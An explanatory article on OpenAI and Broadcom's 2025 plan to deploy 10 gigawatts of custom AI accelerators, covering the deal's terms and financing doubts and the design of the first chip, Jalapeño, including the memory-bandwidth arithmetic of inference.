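# OpenAI and Broadcom's plan for 10 gigawatts of custom AI chips

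## Custom AI chips, gigawatts and the two companies

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Broadcom, an American maker of chips and networking equipment, announced on 13 October 2025 that they would install 10 gigawatts of AI chips designed by OpenAI. They aimed to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). They unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI had never made a chip before, but Broadcom had long helped other companies, including Google, make theirs.

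Jalapeño is an accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best-known kind. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review by Patel and Singh (2026), puts GPUs' share of all accelerator revenue at roughly 80%.

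Nvidia sells the same GPU to anyone who can pay. Its current flagship, Rubin, can train and run models, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) pointed out. Buyers also get CUDA, the Nvidia software that much of the world's AI code is written for. Switching away from CUDA means rewriting core libraries and retraining engineers, which few companies are willing to do, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip*.

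A custom accelerator is designed for one customer and isn't sold on the open market. It is also called an ASIC, for application-specific integrated circuit, or an XPU, Broadcom's name for it. Its designers can leave out whatever the customer doesn't need. Jalapeño's designers left out training, and OpenAI has no plans to offer the chip to others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Specializing this way is risky because a chip takes years to pay off and AI models change faster than that. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips are the better choice where the work is stable and the volume high, and that GPUs remain the flexible default. Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, which makes its money when companies choose custom chips, goes further and says that any company that wants to lead in AI needs its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI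 fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

A custom chip can run models other than its owner's. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) call Jalapeño a general chip for running language models. They watched it run two large models from outside OpenAI.

### Who makes what

OpenAI's architects decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip has, and how data travels between them. Broadcom turns that design into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can manufacture. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024), Broadcom also supplies finished pieces of the design that move data on and off the chip quickly. It supplies the switches that connect the chips to one another as well. In a podcast OpenAI (2025) released with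 the deal, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company could not have built a chip "from a total standstill" without Broadcom.

The factory belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Sending TSMC the finished design is called the tape-out. Reuters' *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year* reported in February 2025 that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months, with no guarantee that the chip will work. If it doesn't, the engineers must find the fault and tape out again. The same report said that designing one version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million, and that the software and surrounding equipment could double that.

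High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, sits beside the processor in the same package. Samsung and SK Hynix are among its makers, and Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies Jalapeño's. The chip uses HBM4, the 2026 generation. One HBM4 stack can deliver 2,048 gigabytes a second, compared with 819 for HBM3, the 2022 generation (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Both HBM and TSMC's capacity to join it to processors were scarce in late 2025, and Tom's Hardware noted that neither OpenAI nor Broadcom controls either.

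Celestica, a Toronto company, supplies the circuit boards and racks and assembles the complete systems, according to a June 2026 announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The racks need a scale-up network, a set of fast links that lets many accelerators work on one model as a single machine. Large models need this network because their parameters do not fit in one chip's memory. Broadcom delivers racks to data centres that OpenAI or its cloud partners run, but does not provide the data centres themselves.

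### One request, from prompt to answer

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over large amounts of data. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers. Training a large model takes weeks, while a user expects a reply within seconds. Tan said in the podcast that the hardware differs accordingly, with training chips getting more computing capacity and networking, and inference chips getting more memory, and faster access to it, relative to their computing capacity.

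Suppose a user pastes a long email into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, units that are often part of a word, and in this case there are 1,024 of them. In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn calculates the timing for a prompt of this length on a model with about 69 billion parameters, each one byte in size. The hardware in the example can perform 3,958 trillion operations and read 6.7 trillion bytes from memory each second.

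In the first phase, prefill, the accelerator processes all 1,024 tokens of the prompt in parallel. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 × 1,024 × 69 billion, or about 141 trillion operations. Attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, adds a few trillion more. At full speed, the arithmetic takes about 37 milliseconds. Reading the parameters from memory takes only about 10 milliseconds because the accelerator reads them once for the whole prompt. The speed of prefill is therefore limited by arithmetic.

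During prefill the model also computes, for each token, sets of numbers known as keys and values, which every later token will consult. They never change once the model has computed them, as Lockwood explains, so the system stores them in a KV cache and avoids rereading the text. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, at two bytes per number, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

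where the first 2 stands for keys and values, and heads are the parallel parts of the attention step. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, this comes to about a third of a megabyte per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would fill 43 gigabytes, next to 140 gigabytes for the model itself.

The second phase, decode, writes the summary one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the accelerator must read all the parameters and the KV cache again. In Finn's example, it reads 69.3 gigabytes of parameters and 16.1 gigabytes of cache for the requests in progress, which takes about 13 milliseconds per token. A 300-token summary would take nearly four seconds, about a hundred times as long as the accelerator takes to read the email. Little of that time goes into arithmetic. One token for one user needs about 138 billion operations, which this hardware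 could finish in 0.035 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time because the data has not arrived. Decode speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data comes out of memory.

The changeover comes when computing takes as long as reading the parameters, which on Finn's hardware happens at 3,958 ÷ (2 × 6.7), or about 295 tokens at once. A prompt of 1,024 tokens is well above that threshold, but decode usually stays below it because it handles one token per user at a time. Operators can process more tokens at once by serving many users in one batch, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But every user needs a separate KV cache, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out, and with long conversations or many users, reading the caches takes up the bandwidth that batching saved.

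Hardware trends have made the imbalance worse. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh estimate that one access to memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the data takes a few. Those values come from an older manufacturing process, but the ratio matters more than the exact numbers. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research arm, lists memory capacity and the time chips spend synchronising with one another as basic limits alongside bandwidth.

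Speculative decoding puts the idle arithmetic units to use. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, which requires reading its parameters only once, the same as for a single token. In an example OpenAI's engineers showed in August 2026 at Hot Chips, a chip industry conference, seven quick runs of the draft model and one pass of the main model yield up to eight tokens (ServeTheHome, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). At that rate, the 300-token summary needs at least 38 passes of the main model, and usually more, because the main model discards everything after the first wrong guess. In multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, the guesses come from a module within the main model. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five,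 so a comparison between two chips means little unless one knows which of them used it.

### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the capacity of a conventional nuclear power plant (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*). When a company announces a gigawatt of compute, it means AI hardware that will need that much electric power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the podcast that the first cluster whose power he could remember drew 2 megawatts, and that OpenAI expected to end 2025 at a little over 2 gigawatts, about a thousand times as much.

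The habit makes sense because power has become the scarce input. Shan and colleagues report that data-centre power currently limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. A company can buy more chips much faster than a utility can extend the grid to a site. With the power supply fixed, the number of tokens a site can sell depends on how many it produces per joule.

A gigawatt is an imprecise measure of computing, though, because it does not fix the number of chips. Each accelerator has a package power rating, the power in watts that its maker specifies for the chip and its memory together. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) lists 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. At those ratings, a gigawatt would power about 1.4 million Jalapeños or half as many GB300s. Both figures are too high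 for a real data centre, where host computers, switches and cooling also take power. The rating also differs from the power a chip actually draws. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño stayed at or below 550 watts. There is also no agreement on where to measure power. OpenAI divides its test results by the chip's rating, while Shan and colleagues use all the power that a site takes from the utility. The two companies did not specify in October 2025 which measure they meant.

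The amount of work per gigawatt varies even more. OpenAI measured a peak of 85,448 tokens a second per kilowatt on GPT-OSS 120B, one of its own open models, and 18,195 on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The chip and its power rating were the same, so the almost fivefold difference came from the model. The GB200 reached 44,960 on GPT-OSS, so by OpenAI's measure a gigawatt of the custom chips does nearly twice the work of a gigawatt of GB200s on that model.

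### How OpenAI came to design a chip

OpenAI took an interest in other companies' chips long before it planned its own. Brockman recalled in the podcast that the company discovered in 2017 that its best results came from scale. It began telling chip start-ups what shape future models would have, but he said many of them "just didn't listen to us".

By 2022, OpenAI was discussing making its own chip. Reuters' *ChatGPT-owner OpenAI is exploring making its own AI chips* (October 2023) reported that the company had weighed this against working more closely with Nvidia or buying from more suppliers, and had examined a chip company it might acquire. Its two motives were chip scarcity and cost. An analyst at the brokerage Bernstein estimated that each ChatGPT query cost roughly 4 cents.

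The next month OpenAI hired Richard Ho as head of hardware. Ho had spent nearly nine years at Google, where he helped lead work on the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's custom accelerator, and then a year at Lightmatter, a start-up working on computing with light. DCD's *OpenAI appoints former Google TPU leader as head of hardware* also describes a job advertisement from the same period for a team, mainly of software engineers, that would help partners adapt their hardware to OpenAI's models, a much more limited task than designing a chip. Altman was meanwhile seeking investors for a separate chip company, code-named Tigris, according to DCD's *OpenAI building first custom AI inference chip with TSMC and Broadcom*.

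Design work began in 2024, though accounts of the month differ. In October 2025 Altman said the two companies had worked together for about 18 months, which implies a start around April 2024. Shan and colleagues date the start to the middle of the year, counting from the hiring of the first team. OpenAI's timeline at Hot Chips put the architecture concept in late 2024. These dates are compatible if talks and hiring came first and the concept was settled months later. That order fits a July 2024 news report, *OpenAI holds talks with Broadcom about developing new AI chip* (Priyanka.G, 2024), which relayed word that OpenAI had decided to develop a server chip, was recruiting former TPU engineers and was still in discussions with Broadcom and other designers.

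By October 2024, Ho and Thomas Norrie, another TPU veteran, led a team of about 20 people. Reuters reported that OpenAI had secured manufacturing capacity at TSMC for 2026 through Broadcom and had dropped the far more expensive idea of building its own network of chip factories. Four months later the team had doubled to 40. Reuters estimated that a programme on the scale of Google's or Amazon's would need hundreds of people.

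Reports differed on the chip's purpose. In October 2024, Reuters described a chip for inference. In February 2025, it described a "training-focused" chip that would still be used mostly for inference. In September 2025, IEEE Techblog's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* mentioned both training and inference. The chip OpenAI unveiled nine months later was for inference only.

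## The agreement of October 2025

The joint announcement of 13 October 2025 consists of a few paragraphs of terms, followed by statements from four executives. Brockman and Charlie Kawwas, the head of Broadcom's chip business, gave a joint interview on CNBC the same day. The announcement set out both the 10 gigawatts and the 2029 end date, which some reports from 2026 present as new.

### The terms, clause by clause

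According to OpenAI (2025), OpenAI "will design the accelerators and systems", and the two companies will develop and deploy them together. A system here is a whole rack, including its accelerators, circuit boards and network. The companies also wrote in the same text that they would "co-develop" the systems, and Altman too described the racks as joint work. He said in OpenAI's podcast that the partners had begun with a chip and started on a complete system only "more recently", once OpenAI saw that it would need one. "OpenAI-designed" is therefore a more accurate description of the chip than of the rack.

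Broadcom is to deploy the racks, "scaled entirely with Ethernet and other connectivity solutions from Broadcom". Ethernet is an open networking standard that many companies make equipment for. The racks will use it both for the scale-up network and for scale-out, which joins racks into larger clusters. Kawwas added that the racks would contain Broadcom's optical links and its parts for PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's processor and attached devices. Nvidia sells its own networking technology, so OpenAI was choosing an alternative to Nvidia's network as well as to its chips. Bass and Ghaffary describe this as OpenAI hedging its bets.

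Supplying whole racks is a bigger role than Broadcom usually plays. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* points out that this role puts Broadcom in competition with some of its own customers, such as Arista Networks, which builds network equipment from Broadcom's chips. The advantage for OpenAI is that a single supplier is responsible when something breaks.

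The companies "targeted" the second half of 2026 for the first racks and the end of 2029 for the last. Altman said in the podcast that the first systems would come at the end of 2026 and that OpenAI would then deploy "very rapidly over the next three years". The companies gave no volumes for individual years. In the same conversation, Kawwas compared AI infrastructure in general with the railways and the internet and said that "this is not going to take five years", meaning that it would take longer. He was not giving a date for the 10 gigawatts.

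Altman called the 10 gigawatts "incremental", meaning they added to the capacity OpenAI was getting from other suppliers. He said OpenAI's recent deals together would raise its capacity from about 2 gigawatts to nearly 30.

### What was binding and what was not

According to the announcement, OpenAI and Broadcom had long-standing agreements to develop the chips together and supply them, and had signed "a term sheet" to deploy racks containing them. So only the chips were under contract at that point. Morrison Foerster, the law firm that advised OpenAI, likewise describes advising on agreements to develop and supply the chips, and does not mention a contract for racks.

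OpenAI and Broadcom did not publish their contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI must buy a minimum volume of chips. A development and supply contract usually sets out who pays for the engineering, who owns the design and on what terms the customer can order chips, but the customer often has no obligation to buy a particular number until it sends a purchase order.

A term sheet is a brief list of the main points of a deal that both sides intend to turn into a full contract. It usually commits them only to keep the talks confidential, perhaps to negotiate in good faith, and sometimes not to negotiate with anyone else for a while. Commercial terms such as quantity, price and delivery dates are normally not binding until the parties sign the contract. The parties can agree otherwise, and this term sheet is not public. But if it followed the usual pattern, Broadcom had no duty in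 October 2025 to deliver 10 gigawatts of racks, and OpenAI had no duty to buy them.

Broadcom (2025) published the same announcement with a cautionary note for investors. In the note, Broadcom classes its statements about the 10-gigawatt collaboration, the racks and their timing as forward-looking, and tells investors not to place "undue reliance" on them. The listed risks include changes in the timing and volume of demand from large customers. American companies routinely attach such notes, and Broadcom would probably have attached one to a firm contract too, so readers can learn little about this deal from it.

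On a call with investors on 11 December 2025, Christopher Rolland, an analyst at Susquehanna, asked Tan whether the OpenAI deal was non-binding. Tan avoided that word and called the 10-gigawatt announcement "an agreement to be aligned" on developing the capacity between 2027 and 2029, according to a transcript by the financial news site AlphaStreet. He had already told another analyst not to expect much in 2026. He distinguished the announcement from the chip programme, which he said was at a very advanced stage and "will have a committed element". As in the October wording, the 10 gigawatts were still a shared intention, and Tan expected firm commitments to come through the chip programme.

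### What the companies left out

OpenAI and Broadcom gave no price, and estimates reported at the time ranged from billions to hundreds of billions of dollars. Engadget's *OpenAI is making its own AI chips with Broadcom's help* cites the Wall Street Journal for "multiple billions of dollars". People familiar with the matter told Bass and Ghaffary that OpenAI planned to spend tens of billions on Broadcom's chips. Their article also puts the chips for one gigawatt at roughly $35 billion, or $350 billion for ten. Even $90 billion, at the upper end of the tens of billions, would pay for 10 gigawatts only if the custom chips cost about a quarter of the going rate. The smaller sums probably cover only the early part of the programme.

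The Next Platform estimated that Broadcom would take in $160 billion to $200 billion over four years, compared with $300 billion to $325 billion for Nvidia GB300 systems drawing the same power. It assumed that custom chips and Ethernet would be much cheaper, but admitted that it knew nothing about the chip. Buildings, cooling and power supply would cost extra. *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* (Cherney and Bajwa, 2025) quotes an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a complete one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, with Nvidia's products making up more than half.

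The companies also did not explain where the money would come from, which later became a matter of dispute. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Bass and Ghaffary how the company would finance the chips. OpenAI did say that the deal had no investment or stock component, so it brought OpenAI no money. By contrast, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI under their deal, and AMD's deal gave OpenAI an option to buy AMD shares. Critics called such arrangements circular, because a supplier puts money into a customer that then spends it on the supplier's products.

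The companies named no sites or data-centre partners, and did not define where they would measure the 10 gigawatts. In the podcast, Altman spoke of "10 gigawatts of these racks" and Kawwas of "10 gigawatts of data centers", but both were speaking casually, so neither phrase can be taken as a definition. If cooling and everything else outside the racks took a fifth of the supply, 10 gigawatts of data centres would hold only 8 gigawatts of racks.

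The announcement also omits the number of chips and whether they are for training or inference. Altman said in the podcast that the partners had designed the chip for inference. Kawwas thought later chips might be for training or research, and Tan expected each new generation of GPT models to need a different chip. The 10 gigawatts would therefore probably consist of several designs, most of which did not exist in October 2025.

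### The $10 billion order that was not OpenAI's

Many people thought they already knew about the deal. On 4 September 2025 Tan had told investors that a new customer, Broadcom's fourth for custom accelerators, had ordered more than $10 billion worth of AI racks for delivery in 2026. He did not name the customer (AlphaStreet, *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Anonymous sources then told Bloomberg that it was OpenAI, in a story The Edge Singapore also carried. Broadcom's shares rose 9.4% the next day, adding $135 billion to its market value.

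Kawwas contradicted this account on the day of the October announcement. Sitting beside Brockman, he said he would love to take a $10 billion purchase order from him, but added, "He has not given me that PO yet", according to CNBC's *Broadcom’s chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn’t OpenAI* (2025). The Next Platform objected that this did not strictly answer the question, although everyone took it as a denial. The midday version of Bass and Ghaffary's article still linked the September order to OpenAI, but a later version did not. In December, Tan named the customer as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

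The September order is therefore no evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to spend. Kawwas's remark implies that OpenAI had not placed even a $10 billion order when it announced the programme. At $35 billion a gigawatt, such an order would have paid for less than 3% of the planned chips. On the December call, analysts asked Tan whether OpenAI was the fifth customer, which had placed a $1 billion order, and he refused to answer.

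### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI's main argument was efficiency. By designing its own chips, it could build what it had learned from developing models "directly into the hardware". Altman said the company could now design everything from the transistors to the token that reaches a ChatGPT user, and fit each part to the others. He wanted the most intelligence from each unit of energy because he expected energy to become the limit. Brockman said OpenAI had looked for kinds of work that existing chips handled poorly. Neither man expected custom chips to replace GPUs. Altman said OpenAI would still need many GPUs because their flexibility makes fast research possible.

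Tan argued that custom chips would make OpenAI more independent, saying, "If you do your own chips, you control your destiny." OpenAI would gain some control, mainly over what the chip does well, but it would still rely on Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers.

OpenAI's executives justified the scale of the plan by pointing to demand. Altman said that when OpenAI made its models ten times more efficient, demand grew twentyfold. Brockman gave the example of Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that prepares personalised material for the user overnight. OpenAI offered it only to Pro subscribers because it lacked the computing power to give it to everyone. Brockman also said that a team's output within OpenAI depended directly on how much computing power it received, and he called 10 gigawatts "a drop in the bucket". These examples show that OpenAI was short of computing power in 2025, but the executives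 gave no figures on whether users would pay enough to cover the cost of 10 more gigawatts.

Broadcom had its own commercial reason for the deal. The announcement presents the deal as proof that custom accelerators and Ethernet are important in AI data centres, and Broadcom sells the technology for both.

### Investors and sceptics

Broadcom's shares rose by as much as 11% on the day and closed up 9.9% at $356.70, according to Bass and Ghaffary, adding more than $150 billion to the company's value. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Deals With Broadcom, AMD Show How Big AI Market Can Be* (2025) noted that it was the shares' best session since April. The increase in value nearly equalled the low end of The Next Platform's estimate of Broadcom's total sales under the deal. Since a company keeps only part of its sales as profit, investors were either counting on business well beyond this deal or valuing it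 very generously.

Others doubted that OpenAI could pay. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, accepted that the company intended to have its own chips, but told reporters that "the rest is fantastical". In Virginia Business' *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to design custom AI chips* (2025), he compares commitments approaching $1 trillion with revenue of $15 billion. Engadget gives expected revenue for 2025 as $13 billion and reports that Altman had told employees he wanted 250 gigawatts within eight years, which would cost around $10 trillion. Altman said this would take new financing tools, but described them only vaguely. OpenAI did not expect to generate more cash than it spent until around the end of the decade, about when the last Broadcom racks were due, so it would have to raise or borrow money throughout the programme.

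RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* calls custom chips "not a sure bet", because Microsoft's and Meta's had run into delays or failed to match Nvidia's performance.

OpenAI addressed the question of money only indirectly, by saying that more computing power would let it sell more services. Gadjo Sevilla, an analyst at eMarketer, gave Cherney and Bajwa a fuller answer. He called the 2026 timetable aggressive but thought OpenAI was better placed than anyone to raise the money, because investors had so much confidence in it. He expected it to combine funding rounds, advance orders, strategic investments, credit, future revenue and help from Microsoft. His answer holds only as long as investors stay confident, and it does not refute Luria, who was comparing the commitments with what OpenAI earned rather than with what it could raise.

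Luria's $1 trillion figure also needs qualifying because it counts announced plans as commitments. If the other deals were as loose as the Broadcom term sheet, OpenAI owed much less than $1 trillion and could scale back its plans if money ran short. The loose terms made the Broadcom deal less risky for OpenAI but also made the full 10 gigawatts less certain.

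## Jalapeño, the first chip

In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Ho told Lorica (2026) that OpenAI's chip project began when Altman and Brockman decided that infrastructure would set AI companies apart and looked for ways to make inference cheaper. Ho's team had no earlier chip to stay compatible with, so it could rethink the whole design. Ho and two colleagues, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary, presented the chip at Hot Chips in August 2026, in a talk titled "You Can Just Build Things … Chips" (Hot Chips, 2026). Much of the architecture follows from the observation that accelerators lose a lot of time waiting for data.

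### Why the arithmetic units wait

An accelerator can run well below both the arithmetic limit on prefill and the memory bandwidth limit on decode. Its arithmetic units then sit idle waiting for data, even though no part of the chip is working at full capacity. The engineer zartbot, in *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the inference chip"), treats this stalling as a separate condition that the usual analysis leaves out.

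GPUs compensate for slow memory by keeping many threads in progress and switching to another group of threads when one has to wait. This works well in prefill and with large batches. With only a few users, there aren't enough other threads to switch to, so the memory delays add to the time users wait for a reply.

A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens a second has about 17 microseconds for each layer. In that time, the chip's cores (its separate processing units) must do their multiplications and exchange the results, because the next layer needs them. A fixed delay of 5 microseconds per layer would take up nearly a third of that time.

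OpenAI's engineers traced the delays to shared memory, synchronisation and network access, according to a slide that zartbot quotes. On a GPU, every core can reach every memory address through a large shared cache. This is convenient for programmers, but the cores share the same paths, so their requests queue up. Nvidia has split the cache into partitions since its Ampere generation. According to zartbot, reaching a distant partition adds about 200 clock cycles on Hopper GPUs and nearly 400 on Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300.

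Synchronisation is slow because the cores run independently. A memory fence makes cores wait until their earlier writes are visible to the other cores. Because cores become ready at unpredictable times, the hardware has to check them all. Messages that leave the chip go through a few shared controllers, where messages from hundreds of cores may have to queue.

Zartbot describes these weaknesses as a tradeoff for generality and thinks Nvidia's choices were right when it made them, because they made parallel programming much easier. OpenAI was designing for a narrower job, so it could give up some of that convenience.

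### Memory slices and two networks

The team's main answer was to keep data close to the core that needs it. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each with its own portion of the high-bandwidth memory. If the split is even, each core slice has about 3.4 gibibytes and can read it at 240 gigabytes a second. The data travels over a short path with little competition. According to zartbot, the design omits the large shared cache. Engineers call this memory layout NUMA, for non-uniform memory access, because a core reaches some of the memory faster than the rest.

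The layout only helps if the data is already in the right slice, so software has to decide where to put each part of the model and the KV cache. Suppose a layer multiplies 8,192 input numbers by a matrix with 8,192 rows. Software could give each slice 128 rows and the 128 inputs that go with them. Each slice would read only its own memory, but its results would be incomplete because every output is a sum over all 8,192 inputs. The 64 slices would then have to add up their partial sums before the next step.

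Language models need this kind of exchange in every layer, so OpenAI gave it a dedicated network, called the collective network. It has high bandwidth and low delay, and it handles a few common patterns. Because these patterns are known in advance, software can overlap the exchange with other computation, as Shan and colleagues explain.

All other traffic uses a more flexible, general network on the chip. Cores also use it to reach the scale-up network that links the chip to others. Shan and colleagues believe that the simpler memory system and network save a lot of power compared with Nvidia's and Google's designs, but they don't quantify the saving.

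### A matrix engine that holds its weights still

Each core has three kinds of arithmetic hardware. A matrix engine does the large matrix multiplications. Vector units handle the simpler steps between them, such as rescaling a list of numbers, and 64-bit scalar units work on one number at a time.

The matrix engine is a weight-stationary systolic array, the same broad type that Google uses in its TPUs. It is a grid of small multipliers, each of which holds one weight (a learned parameter of the model) in place while inputs move across the grid from left to right and partial sums move down it.

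A grid of four multipliers can show how this works. The top row holds the weights 1 and 2, and the bottom row holds 3 and 4. Two tokens arrive, one after the other. The first is the numbers 5 and 6, and the second is 7 and 8. For each token, the first number enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one step later.

| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
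|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 5 + 3 × 6 = 23 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 2 × 7 = 14 | 7 + 3 × 8 = 31 | 10 + 4 × 6 = 34 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 4 × 8 = 46 |

The results come out at the bottom, 23 and 34 for the first token and 31 and 46 for the second. The engine loaded four weights and used each twice. With a thousand tokens, it would use each a thousand times, and the idle steps at the start and end would hardly matter.

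TechInsights, in *OpenAI Jalapeño: The Architectural Decisions Behind Its Inference Efficiency*, says that this arrangement suits inference because a model uses the same weights billions of times. It does so over its lifetime, but the saving depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. A large model has far more weights than the grid can hold, so the engine must keep replacing blocks of weights. In decode for a single user, it uses each weight for only one token before replacing it. Holding weights still therefore helps most in prefill, in large batches and when the main model checks several guesses in speculative decoding.

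A large grid also wastes capacity on small or awkwardly sized matrices. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a grid with 256 columns, which leaves 212 of the 512 places empty. A grid with 64 columns needs five passes and leaves only 20 of 320 places empty. According to Shan and colleagues, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and the start-up Etched's chips have very large arrays and can need big batches or dimensions that divide evenly to run efficiently. Jalapeño's engine supports smaller shapes. How much this helps depends on how small they are, Shan and colleagues note, but it should make the chip less sensitive to a particular model's dimensions, which matters because the chip has to run models designed after it went to the factory.

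### Caches and prefetching instead of planned transfers

Jalapeño's least conventional design choice is inside its cores. Shan and colleagues say that every other accelerator they have looked at gives its cores a scratchpad, a small memory managed by software. The program requests each transfer from main memory, waits at a barrier until the data has arrived and then starts computing. Each barrier adds a fixed delay, which is small next to the computing time for a large batch but can be a large part of the total time for a single user.

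Jalapeño's cores have a cache, which keeps recently used data automatically, and they execute instructions out of order. When one instruction is waiting for data, the core runs later instructions whose data is ready. Processors in ordinary computers have worked this way for decades. This design removes many of the barriers, so small jobs can run closer to the hardware's limits.

A cache only helps if the data arrives before the core needs it, so the chip has to request data early, or prefetch it. To use its full bandwidth, it must keep an amount of data in transit equal to the bandwidth multiplied by the delay. If memory took half a microsecond to respond, a core slice reading 240 gigabytes a second would need to keep about 120 kilobytes in transit. With half that amount, it would use only half its bandwidth. Requesting the wrong data would waste bandwidth and cache space.

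### The specifications

The chip has one large compute die, nearly as large as lithography machines can print in one piece. TSMC makes it on N3P, a version of its 3-nanometre process. A smaller die handles the connections to other chips. OpenAI chose high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it wanted both high throughput and fast replies. Many other inference accelerators use cheaper memory, as Tom's Hardware noted when OpenAI unveiled the chip.

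| Feature | Jalapeño |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 3 nm (N3P) |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 13.4 petaflops |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 3.4 petaflops |
| Memory | 216 GiB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s |
| Package power rating | 700 W |
| Clock speed | 1.70 GHz in the lab, up to 1.80 GHz planned |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The 4-bit format, MXFP4, saves space by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. The chip is four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so it reaches its top speed only with models that still work well at the lower precision.

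These figures do not all describe the same version of the chip. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI ran all its August tests on A0, the first version to come back from the factory. A revised version, B0, was in production at that time. Shan and colleagues attribute the 13.4 petaflops to B0 and expect it to do about 25% more work per watt than A0. ServeTheHome's list of specifications from OpenAI's slides also gives 13.4 petaflops but does not name a version.

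The clock speeds probably divide the same way, with 1.70 GHz for A0 and 1.80 GHz for B0. If the 13.4 petaflops figure is based on the higher clock, A0 peaks at about 12.7 petaflops. A 6% faster clock can't explain a 25% gain in efficiency, so most of the improvement must come from other changes. In June, OpenAI said its samples were already running at the frequency planned for production. The target has apparently gone up since then.

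Rubin, the Nvidia chip that also uses HBM4, is the closest comparison. One of its two compute dies is about as large as Jalapeño's, comes from the same TSMC process and reaches 17.5 petaflops, but it needs 900 to 1,150 watts, according to Shan and colleagues. At 900 watts, it does almost the same amount of arithmetic per watt as Jalapeño. Jalapeño's advantage is in memory bandwidth per watt. A complete Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. At 1,800 watts, that is 12 gigabytes a second per watt, compared with 22 for Jalapeño.

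Jalapeño also has less arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth than Rubin. With 4-bit weights, it spends as long computing as reading weights from memory when it processes about 218 tokens at once (13,400 ÷ (4 × 15.4)), compared with about 400 for Rubin. Jalapeño can therefore keep its arithmetic units busy with roughly half as many tokens in progress, which helps when the operator has to keep batches small to give users quick replies.

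OpenAI also planned for manufacturing defects, which are hard to avoid on a die this large. It can switch off faulty cores and memory channels and still use the rest of the chip.

### How fast decode could go

For a single user, the ceiling that memory sets on decode speed is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Llama 3 70B is a convenient example because it is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. At 4 bits each, its 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one Jalapeño. Dividing 15,400 gigabytes a second by 35 gives a ceiling of 440 tokens a second. The chip must also read the KV cache, which adds 2.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and lowers the ceiling to about 410 tokens a second. At 128,000 tokens the cache reaches 43 gigabytes, more than the model itself, and the ceiling falls to just under 200.

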